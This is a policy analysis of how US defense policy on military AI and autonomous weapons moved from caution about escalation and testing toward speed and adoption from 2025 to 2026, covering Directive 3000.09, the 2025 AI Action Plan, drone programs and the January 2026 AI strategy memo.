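# The turn from escalation caution to speed and adoption in US defense policy since 2025

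## What US policy said about military AI and escalation before 2025

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, plan supply, steer drones and, in some weapons, choose targets. One long-standing worry is that this could cause escalation, in which a dispute turns violent or a limited war grows without any government having chosen it. US rules on military AI come mainly from the White House and the Pentagon (the Defense Department, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025). Since January 2025 both have treated fast adoption as the main goal and slowness as the main risk. Their earlier documents put more weight on human judgment, testing and the prevention of mistaken attacks. Before 2025 US officials wrote a good deal about accidents and the laws of war, but very little about AI drawing two states into a conflict.

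### How machine speed could cause a war

Software can sense, decide and act faster than people can follow or correct. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, called the resulting pace of combat "machine speed". Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green quoted him in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) and wrote that whichever side adopts such systems gains an advantage, because its forces can react sooner than forces that wait for a human decision. Each side therefore has a reason to automate more of the work.

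Suppose two rivals have both done so, and their forces are operating close together in a crisis. One side's system mistakes a drone's swerve for an attack and fires. The other side's system returns fire. The first system now detects a real attack and fires again. After the first mistake, both systems work as designed. By the time an officer on either side works out what happened, there are losses, and political leaders have very little time to decide whether they are at war.

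Writers on the subject use the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated systems on opposing sides start or widen before people can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and amplified ordinary price movements. Some shares fell to as little as one cent and rebounded within minutes, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official, pointed out that regulators have since installed circuit breakers that take a stock offline when its price moves too fast, but battlefields have none. Markets also recovered quickly in 2010, whereas *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that a spiral of automated attacks could do catastrophic harm.

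Lost time matters most near the nuclear threshold. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argued that if sustained thinking makes leaders more likely to back away from nuclear use, weapons that speed up a conventional war weaken that safeguard. They also allowed that autonomous systems could have the opposite effect, by giving countries more time and making military communications harder to disrupt. Much depends on whether commanders use the minutes a machine saves them to think or to strike sooner.

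The argument rests on an analogy and on reasoning about incentives, rather than on a war that began this way. The analogy is loose in places, because trading programs interact all day by design, while rival states' weapons seldom meet and their owners can order them to hold fire. Horowitz's later *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists speed as a danger alongside miscalculation by machines, accidents and the bypassing of human "firebreaks". Horowitz stressed how uncertain all of this remains, and expected the outcome to depend fundamentally on whether states can still retaliate after a nuclear attack.

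One remedy is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve a given action before the system can carry it out. In the example above, that rule would stop the exchange at the first shot or the first reply, but it would also remove the speed that made the system attractive. The Pentagon has never adopted human approval as a general rule for weapons.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's standing policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The first version dates from November 2012. Scharre led the group that drafted it, according to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The version in force in January 2025, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to support reviewers, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which wanted far stricter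 rules, also found that the new text did not radically change the old policy.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. Semi-autonomous weapons, which include many homing missiles, engage only targets that an operator has selected.

Both classes must meet the same basic standard. Their design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The Pentagon did not define "appropriate". The policy permits weapons that attack without a further human decision, so the standard does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander may exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where, when and against what to activate the weapon.

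New autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials, twice. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both before formal development and before fielding; the under secretary for research joins them the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. Before development they check, among other things, that:

- the design permits appropriate human judgment
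- it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets
- plans exist for realistic testing
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before a system is fielded, reviewers check results rather than plans, including whether engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole review.

The directive requires testing to show that a weapon works "against adaptive adversaries" and to include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". A weapon must also finish its engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". This is the closest the directive comes to a mechanism for halting escalation, though it can stop only one side's weapon and not the exchange between two sides.

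The directive was written to prevent "unintended engagements", defined as force that hits people or things its users "did not intend to be the targets of U.S. military operations", including excessive collateral damage. It deals with accidents and legality, and the words "escalation" and "stability" do not appear in it. A lawful strike that destroys only its intended target, such as a radar, is not an unintended engagement under this definition, even if it starts a war.

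Rules against mistaken attacks reduce the chance of an erroneous first shot, one of the triggers in the flash-war argument, but they do not address how the other side's machines will respond to a deliberate one. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a RAND Corporation study, had recommended evaluating the escalatory potential of new systems and operating concepts. The 2023 review lists seven checks before development and seven before fielding, but none covers this. Reviewers could still raise the matter, since the working group includes the Joint Staff's strategy directorate, but they are not required to.

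The gaps in coverage also include systems relevant to escalation. Supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases and crewed platforms need no senior review, and neither do supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, provided they fire at equipment and not people. These exemptions make sense as a rule about accidents, but rival drones defending themselves at close quarters are roughly the scenario in the flash-war argument. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, where machine speed is routine. Horowitz, who by then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, said that other policies govern them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

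Outsiders could not easily tell how often the review was used in practice. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say in late 2023 whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under assessment.

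### Ethical principles and the Political Declaration

The directive covers only weapons. For all other military AI, the Pentagon relied on five ethical principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020 and the 2023 directive reprints. Under these principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". "Reliable" requires well-defined uses and testing throughout a system's life.

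The "governable" principle bears most directly on escalation. It requires engineers to build in the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Halting a flash war requires such an off switch, but the switch works only if someone notices the problem in time and is willing to turn off a defense while the other side is still firing.

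The Biden administration then promoted these ideas abroad through the Political Declaration, a set of guidelines on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. US officials launched it in The Hague in February 2023 and issued the final text that November. It is not legally binding and adds no obligations under international law, as Steene and Jenks (2023) explained in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped to develop the declaration. Its ten measures, which apply to everything from weapons to payroll software, cover legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training, testing and the ability to deactivate systems.

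The declaration's opening paragraph calls for military AI to "enhance international security" and to "minimize unintended bias and accidents". No measure mentions escalation. The February version had twelve practices, and *US publishes declaration of responsible use of AI in the military operations* (Das, 2023) listed nuclear weapons safety among the subjects they covered. The final text has ten, none of which covers nuclear weapons.

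The US fact sheet that accompanied the declaration, quoted by Steene and Jenks, does mention escalation. Officials wrote that responsible militaries will use AI in ways that "lower risk and bolster stability", and that getting better information to decision-makers faster "could help avoid unintended escalation". This is the clearest reference to escalation in this group of documents, and in it US officials presented faster AI as a cure. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green had made the same optimistic case in 2019, but alongside a pessimistic one that the officials left out.

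By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). As of November 2023, China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had not, Bajak reported. Their absence limited the declaration's use against flash wars, because preventing one requires restraint from both sides. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre had argued that military AI could raise the risk of inadvertent conflict. They had also proposed confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps between rivals, such as hotlines or notifications, meant to prevent misreading and accidental conflict. The declaration set a standard of conduct among countries that were mostly not military rivals.

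### The October 2024 memorandum and its framework

The last major document of the period was NSM-25, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Trump rescinded in June 2026. It told agencies to monitor and reduce nine kinds of risk from their own use of AI, including danger to life and property, invasion of privacy, discrimination, poor performance, and manipulation by foreign states. One of the nine is close to a battlefield risk: operators who do not understand a system's limits may lose the "ability to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The list does not include the risk that interactions between machines could lead to conflict between states. The memorandum's reference to a "stable" order concerns the international governance of AI. The memorandum also had a classified annex, so the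 public text may not contain the whole policy.

A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), turned the memorandum into rules, including some firm limits. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights, or to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained personnel. They also could not use AI to "remove a human 'in the loop'" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This nuclear ban is the strongest limit on escalation in any of these documents, although the White House listed the banned use among those with unacceptable risk and did not mention escalation as the reason. A month after the framework's release, Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed human control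 over nuclear use.

For conventional weapons, the framework referred agencies to Directive 3000.09. It also instructed them to follow the Political Declaration, an otherwise voluntary international text. "High-impact" uses of AI needed a risk assessment, realistic testing and, where practicable, independent evaluation. These included AI used as a principal basis for decisions that could create significant risks to national security or international norms. An official worried about military escalation could have invoked that wording, although none of the listed examples concerns escalation. In the framework's oversight rules, the word "escalation" refers to raising a problem with a superior, not to conflict.

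### Speed was already a goal

The US government also wanted to adopt military AI quickly. In November 2023 the Pentagon released its *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*, which replaced its 2018 AI strategy. The first aim was "decision advantage", defined by five outcomes that included "fast, precise, and resilient kill chains" (a kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). Developers were to measure deployment time "in hours or days, not months or years". One of the strategy's goals was to "strengthen governance and remove policy barriers". The strategy concluded, "We cannot afford to wait," because military competitors were adopting the same technologies.

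The Pentagon expected to reduce risks through use, managing them "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment". The risks it discussed were technical vulnerabilities, theft by adversaries, bias and threats to privacy. It used "stability" to refer to software. The Pentagon expected faster adoption to strengthen deterrence against China, and the strategy did not warn that it might weaken it. The strategy paired speed with responsibility or testing more often than later documents did. Reforms were to proceed "with speed and responsibility", and successful tools would spread only "after rigorous testing". Biden made the same pairing a year later in NSM-25, writing that without "responsible speed" the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors".

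The Replicator program put the idea into practice. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense who had signed the 2023 directive, announced it in August 2023 as a way to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of cheap, expendable autonomous systems in several domains within 18 to 24 months. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) lists self-piloting ships and uncrewed aircraft among its examples. DefenseScoop reported from the launch speech that the purpose was to deliver the systems "at the volume and velocity required to deter aggression".

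Officials insisted that people would always remain in control. Experts told Bajak that faster data processing and direct communication between machines would inevitably push people into supervisory roles, especially if militaries used lethal drones in swarms. Both could be true because supervision counts as a form of control under Directive 3000.09. In late 2024 Hicks added a second group of air and sea systems, and software to make the other systems more autonomous. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) gave the deadline for the first thousands of systems as August 2025, so the next administration would have to meet it.

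## 2025: AI policy becomes a race

President Trump began undoing Biden's AI policy on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, from October 2023. The count comes from the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025), which rescinded more Biden actions that March.

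The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which Trump signed three days later, made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump's advisers had 180 days to write a plan for achieving this. They also had to identify any agency actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them. The new order's first section states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but the later sections revoke nothing by name and treat Biden's order as already revoked.

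Neither January order cancelled the main rules on military AI, but both put NSM-25, Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, under review. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* states that it was issued to carry out a section of the revoked order, so it fell within the new review. Trump had also told the national security adviser to examine every Biden-era national security memorandum and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. NSM-25 nevertheless remained in effect until Trump replaced it in June 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Its companion framework, which banned removing the human from nuclear launch decisions, therefore remained formally in effect throughout 2025. It is harder to know whether officials kept applying rules they expected to lose.

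The current version of Directive 3000.09 could not count as an action taken under Biden's order, because the Pentagon had issued it nine months earlier. Neither could the five ethical principles of 2020, which date from Trump's first term. The January orders changed the stated aim of policy but left the rules for weapons unchanged.

### The AI Action Plan

The plan Trump had asked for, "Winning the Race", came out on July 23, 2025. On its opening page, quoted in Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’*, officials compared the competition over AI, in which China is the main rival, to the space race. They wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits".

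The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the bottleneck for AI as "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organizations, and calls for a "try-first" culture to address it. The passage is mostly about American industry, with healthcare as the example, but one of the actions listed under it is for the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to regularly compare how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI in national security, and to adapt their own adoption efforts to the result.

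This recommendation would tie the pace of American adoption to estimates of other countries' pace. If analysts overestimate how much AI the Chinese military uses, the Pentagon has a reason to hurry, and Chinese planners watching the Pentagon may decide to hurry too. The recommendation covers only the level of adoption, not how well a rival's systems work or how closely its officers supervise them, which would matter more for judging the risk of an accidental clash.

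Breaking Defense counted about 19 recommended actions in the plan that mention the Pentagon. Most give it a role in government-wide work, such as security standards for data centers. Five concern the department itself. The White House introduced those five by saying that the United States "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to keep its global preeminence, while also ensuring "that its use of AI is secure and reliable".

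Two of the five recommendations are about people. The Pentagon should identify the skills its workforce needs to use AI at scale and teach them, and it should turn the Senior Military Colleges (universities with large cadet corps, such as Texas A&M and The Citadel) into centers of AI research and teaching.

Another is an "AI & Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground". The first step is only to work out what such a facility would require, and Breaking Defense could not establish whether it would be a physical range or a simulation. The facility could supply the tests against adaptive adversaries that Directive 3000.09 requires. A simulator in which two sides' systems meet thousands of times would also be one of the few ways to look for a flash war before it happens, though the White House did not mention that use.

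The recommendation on workflows goes furthest. Under it, the Pentagon would list priority tasks for automation, drawn from its "major operational and enabling functions". Once AI can do one of these tasks successfully, the Pentagon should try to move it to AI permanently and "as quickly as practicable". Because the list covers "operational" functions, it could include war planning as well as payroll. The recommendation doesn't define success or suggest that staff keep practicing the old method in case the new one fails.

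The last of the five is that the Pentagon should sign agreements with cloud companies that give it priority access to computing power in a national emergency, so that it can "fully leverage these technologies during a significant conflict". That is sensible planning if the military will depend on AI in wartime, and it shows how much officials already expected it to.

The plan recommends the five actions to agencies but does not order them, so its publication did not immediately change how US forces used AI. It sets no deadlines for the actions and cannot fund them. DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) notes that the plan also does not name the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, the obvious body to do the work.

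### What the plan says about reliability

The second half of the sentence containing "aggressively" also has substance behind it. The White House conceded that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood", that engineers often cannot explain a given output, and that this unpredictability makes such systems hard to use in defense and other areas "where lives are at stake". This admission of technical ignorance is blunter than most of what Biden's officials published about military AI.

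Several recommendations follow from it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds the Pentagon's riskier research, should lead a program on interpretability (working out why a model produces its output), control, and robustness against deliberate attempts to fool a system. The Pentagon and other agencies should invite academics to attack AI systems and report the weaknesses. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation should help agencies run their own evaluations and, with national security agencies, test whether leading models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Another recommendation is for "secure, real-world" testbeds, though these are for civilian fields such as farming and transport.

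The Pentagon should also "continue to refine" its Responsible AI toolkits. The Biden administration built these detailed checklists for officials running AI programs, basing them on the 2020 principles. Breaking Defense pointed out that the toolkits had survived the change of government and apparently won White House approval.

In July 2025, officials kept their caution about unreliable machines but gave it a different justification, that reliability makes adoption possible. They argued that breakthroughs in interpretability and control would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in high-stakes national security work. This need not make the research any worse, and a commander who cannot trust a system will not use it. The weakness is that the White House did not say whether reliability or adoption should take priority when a system is useful and available now but unproven.

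Like earlier policy, the plan also does not address how reliable systems on two sides might react to each other. Its section on diplomacy covers exports of American technology, chip controls and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. It does not propose talks with China on military AI or mention the Political Declaration.

### Drones first

Hegseth's drone memorandum had a more direct effect. Trump had signed two drone orders on June 6, one to expand American production and one to defend US airspace. Hegseth followed on July 10, two weeks before the Action Plan, with the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025). Its covering letter contains the year's clearest statement of the new attitude: drone technology is advancing so fast that "our major risk is risk-avoidance". Hegseth added that "self-imposed restrictions" would not be allowed to hinder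 lethality.

The restrictions that Hegseth actually rescinded were two guidance documents, from 2021 and 2022, on buying and operating drones under a law against Chinese components. The law itself still applied. The memorandum then moved a good deal of authority down the ranks, for drones of up to about 55 pounds:

- Colonels and Navy captains could buy, test and train with them, including models that their own troops had printed.
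- Boards that review requests to arm a small drone had to respond within 30 days.
- The services would count small drones as consumables, like ammunition, and exempt nearly all of them from airworthiness rules.
- Contracting officers' ratings would depend on speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness.

Hegseth was more careful about autonomy than the letter suggests. The same colonels could test autonomous drones only if these were "non-lethal" and flew "in controlled environments". The memorandum does not mention or waive Directive 3000.09, so a drone that chooses its own targets still needed senior review. Most of the drones the Pentagon later bought are first-person-view models, which a pilot steers through a camera. Large numbers of them may change a battle, but they do not by themselves remove a person from the decision to strike.

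Hegseth's memorandum called for units to log data every day for "nightly model retraining" and to be able to update software within hours of an automated cybersecurity check. That check looks for security flaws but does not test whether a retrained model can still distinguish a tank from a tractor, and the version that testers approved may be weeks out of date. This is a modest problem for a piloted drone but would be a serious one for an autonomous weapon, and the memorandum leaves it to other rules.

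The Pentagon did start buying drones faster, but not nearly as fast as it had promised. Hegseth had promised expendable drones for every squad by the end of 2026. The Pentagon then asked industry for more than 300,000, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025). It chose suppliers through a series of flying competitions called Gauntlets. The winners of the first were to deliver 22,320 drones within four and a half months. After more than five months, they had delivered 13,440, according to the program's own tracker, cited in Roblin's *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). Only three of the eleven companies had finished. The likely cause was a shortage of motors, batteries and chips from outside China, which cutting red tape could not fix.

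Drone quality improved faster. In the first competition, 24% of the drones flew 10 kilometers, while in the second, all eleven models tested at long range reached 15, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more drones, toward a total of over 200,000 by 2027. Much of what reached troops in the field was defensive. One Pentagon office sent about 25,000 systems to US forces in the Middle East in 2026, and more than 24,000 of them were counter-drone systems, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026).

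### What became of Replicator

Replicator, the Biden-era program to field thousands of autonomous systems, reached its deadline in August 2025. Current and former officials suggested it had delivered hundreds, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). A former director of the effort said thousands more were on contract. The exact figure is classified, and some members of Congress complained they could not get basic information about the program.

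The new administration kept Replicator but renamed it. By November the whole portfolio had moved to a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group inside US Special Operations Command, the Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025). The group was running wargames and working on larger attack drones with longer range, officials said in Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* (2025). A 2026 history of the program from Harvard's Belfer Center also concludes that its core endures.

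In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the group, up from $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That June, in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), Hegseth still conceded that the country had been "slow to field these capabilities at scale", and put the group under a single manager for nearly all uncrewed systems. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that an Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin work by October 2027, although a new combatant command needs legislation.

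Trump's officials wanted the same thing Biden's had sought through Replicator, but in much greater quantity, so 2025 is hard to describe as a clean break.

### November and December

In November 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, cut its list of critical technology areas from fourteen to six: applied AI, biomanufacturing, logistics under attack, quantum and battlefield information, directed energy (lasers, for example) and hypersonic weapons. A shorter list can steer research money and senior officials' attention, but it did not change any rule on the use of AI. The old list had an entry for "trusted AI and autonomy", while the new one has "applied AI". The new wording fits the year's emphasis on speed and adoption, but it is weak evidence of how engineers test AI systems.

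GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website launched on December 9, reached far more people. It offers staff commercial AI models, beginning with a government version of Google's Gemini. About three million service members, civilian employees and contractors became eligible to use it for unclassified work such as research and drafting. The White House had recommended in the Action Plan that federal employees get access to leading language models wherever these would help, and the Pentagon acted on this within five months. Hegseth presented the site as the future of American warfare, but in practice it was an office tool, and its first risks were wrong answers and careless handling of data. It made commercial models part of ordinary military work a month before the January 2026 strategy memo.

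The White House published its National Security Strategy a few days before the launch of GenAI.mil. The strategy names AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems among the technologies that will decide future military power, and it calls for American technology and standards to lead the world. It also calls for cheap defenses against drones and missiles, which recent wars had shown to cost far less than the systems that shoot them down. A strategy of this kind sets priorities and does not give instructions to drone units or test ranges. It lists strategic stability as an aim in relations with Russia but does not connect it with AI. It seeks to deter a war over Taiwan by preserving American military superiority, but does not discuss whether faster, more automated forces might make such a war harder to avoid.

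## January 2026: the Pentagon's AI strategy memo

Hegseth signed the AI strategy memo on January 9, 2026, and the Department of War (2026) released it three days later, when he gave a speech about it at SpaceX's launch site in Texas. In the six-page memo, he ordered every part of the Pentagon to help build an "AI-first" fighting force. The memo covered all military AI, from office chatbots to targeting, whereas his July 2025 drone memorandum had covered one class of equipment. It also tied deadlines, rankings and money to the speed of adoption.

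Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes the January memo as the third such strategy in four years and says it has much in common with the 2023 version. Hegseth was far more specific about how to speed up adoption.

### The seven projects

The strategy relies mainly on seven "pace-setting projects": three for combat, two for intelligence and two for office work. Each has a single leader who must show progress every month to the deputy secretary of defense and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Military users had six months to hold a first demonstration. Every service, combatant command and defense agency also had to pick at least three projects of its own to run the same way, and the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) would rank these "by speed and impact".

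Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. At its first event, the day before Hegseth signed the memo, troops at Camp Blanding, Florida, launched four piloted-type drones, some carrying live explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. One drone guided the other three. An official quoted in DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) said that a single operator had commanded the group, but did not specify whether AI had played any part.

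The CDAO's *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026), a call for proposals issued in March, set much more demanding requirements for the next event. Companies were to fly at least four small drones at once, with software from several vendors and with poor or jammed radio links. The drones were to complete whole missions autonomously, including "Find, Fix, Finish", military shorthand for locating, tracking and attacking a target. They were also to work "in a non-deterministic manner", so that the same situation need not produce the same behavior twice. This makes a swarm harder for an enemy to predict but also harder to test, since a swarm that passes a test may behave differently the next time. The CDAO planned a competition, called a Crucible, every quarter, and wanted successful swarms ready for combat units in 90 days or less.

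The CDAO placed all of this "under meaningful human command" but did not define the phrase. If radio links fail, people have to exercise most of that command before launch.

Agent Network covers "AI-enabled battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". AI agents are programs, usually built on language models, that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Pentagon launched the project in June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The project builds on work by Palantir, which supplies the Pentagon's Maven targeting software, and by Lumbra, whose software coordinates AI agents. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are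 partners.

Officials stated that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and they promised rigorous testing and oversight. If that description holds, Directive 3000.09 probably does not apply, because it covers only weapons. A person still makes each decision, but the software filters which of thousands of reports seem to matter and which options that person sees. A commander who receives options in seconds could use the hours saved to check them, but faces pressure not to if superiors are measuring how quickly the commander acts. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

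Project Grant is the hardest of the seven to understand. Hegseth described it as moving deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, added in his May testimony to Congress (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026) that the project breaks down barriers between military and intelligence data, which fall under separate bodies of law. Indo-Pacific Command co-leads the project.

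A static posture is presumably a force that stays in a known place, such as bombers at a fixed base, while analysts guess at its effect on a rival. Under "dynamic pressure", commanders might vary patrols, deployments and exercises, use AI to measure how the rival reacts, and adjust. The rival is probably China, since Indo-Pacific Command is involved. If this reading is right, Project Grant bears more directly on the risk of an unintended war than any other project on the list. Good analysis could warn a commander that a pattern of patrols is alarming Beijing. But rivals react to ordinary patrols all the time and very rarely go to war over them, so a model would have almost no data on how much pressure would start a war. Hegseth did not mention that danger anywhere in the memo, which uses "escalate" only to mean referring a problem to a superior.

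He gave the other four projects a line or two each:

- Ender's Foundry develops simulations. Stanley told Congress that it would use data from live exercises to work out new tactics and improve cooperation between people and machines.
- Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into "weapons in hours not years". On that timescale the product is presumably software, such as new settings for a jammer.
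- GenAI.mil would expand to all classification levels, and Hegseth announced that xAI's Grok would join Gemini on the site.
- Enterprise Agents is a playbook for building agents that do office work.

The office projects spread quickly. Stanley testified that by May, GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users and the Pentagon had deployed over 60,000 agents through it.

### Deadlines, metrics and waivers

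Hegseth told the CDAO to set "deployment velocity and operational cycle-time metrics" for all seven projects and report on them monthly. In his speech, he said these would become the benchmarks for programs across the department. Future funding would depend mainly on two other measures, usage and "mission impact". He did not ask for a count of errors, false alarms or near misses. The CDAO could include them under "mission impact", but a project leader whose ranking depends on speed has little reason to volunteer them.

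The CDAO must also arrange with suppliers for the newest commercial models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and must treat this as a "primary procurement criterion". Hegseth reasoned that models improve so fast that troops should not rely on ones that are "months or years old".

The main obstacle is security approval, because software needs an authorization to operate before it can run on a military network. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School paper, found that this routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. In the Army, approval for an office network does not carry over to devices in the field. Hegseth ordered offices to accept one another's approvals more readily, which would save time without removing a check. Testing would still be a problem, because a new model may fail at tasks its predecessor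 did well, and a monthly cycle leaves little time to find out which. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief of the CDAO, said in April that its testers were working "tirelessly" on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of work that includes AI (Potomac Officers Club, *Agent Network*, 2026).

Hegseth also tied funding for exercises and experiments to their use of AI. The Pentagon's cost assessment office will review those that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomy "for resourcing adjustment", which presumably means a cut. That threat may help where habit is the only obstacle to adoption. But it also discourages units from practicing how to fight when their drones are jammed or their AI fails, which becomes more important as the force depends more on AI.

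The strongest instrument is the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under Michael and has authority to "waive non-statutory requirements" and to refer other obstacles upward for immediate resolution. Lopez reported for the Pentagon, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, that Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team" in the speech. Anyone who refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days.

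It is unclear what the Board is supposed to do about testing. Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must "eliminate blockers to" a list of activities that includes "test and evaluation and certification". Read literally, this means removing obstacles to testing, which are a real problem. Nathan Ecelbarger, whose drone association helped run the Camp Blanding event, told DefenseScoop that red tape prevents such tests at many bases. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and the word "other" implies that testing is itself one of those policies. A program manager could cite the sentence to justify either more testing or less, and the monthly metrics create an incentive to do less.

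Hegseth signed two companion memoranda the same day, which the law firm Holland & Knight summarizes in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. One splits up Advana, the Pentagon's main data platform. Part of it becomes a War Data Platform that supplies standardized data to AI agents, while a separate team handles the financial audits that Advana also supports.

The other makes Michael the Pentagon's sole chief technology officer, abolishes three coordinating bodies and gives him a new group to clear "bureaucratic blockers". Six organizations now operate under him, including the CDAO and the Test Resource Management Center, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026). Michael therefore receives the speed reports, runs the board that waives requirements and oversees much of the testing. Under Directive 3000.09, he is also one of three officials who must approve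 an autonomous weapon before formal development. Giving one office so much authority should produce quick decisions and clear responsibility. But an official well placed to insist on a slow test must also answer for delays, and Michael said in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

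### When a swarm meets a testing requirement

Suppose a company's drones do well at a Crucible and a combat unit wants them within 90 days. Engineers then rewrite the software that divides targets among the drones, and testers want four more months to try the new version on data the company has never seen. Could anyone tell the testers to skip the extra testing?

The Crucible raises few difficulties under the Department of Defense directive, which defines "fielding" as operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A swarm can therefore fly at Camp Blanding without the approval that officials must give before fielding. An early prototype also may not have reached "formal development", the stage at which the directive requires the first approval.

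Once the unit wants the swarm for operations, the need for senior review depends on how the swarm finds targets. If an operator selects a particular column of tanks and the drones divide it among themselves, the swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the drones search a valley for any tank of a certain model, the swarm is autonomous and needs the review. Stanley called Swarm Forge "semi-autonomous" in May, although the CDAO had asked companies for "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions that include the attack. The program could include both kinds of swarm. The directive would require realistic testing for both, and further testing after later software changes.

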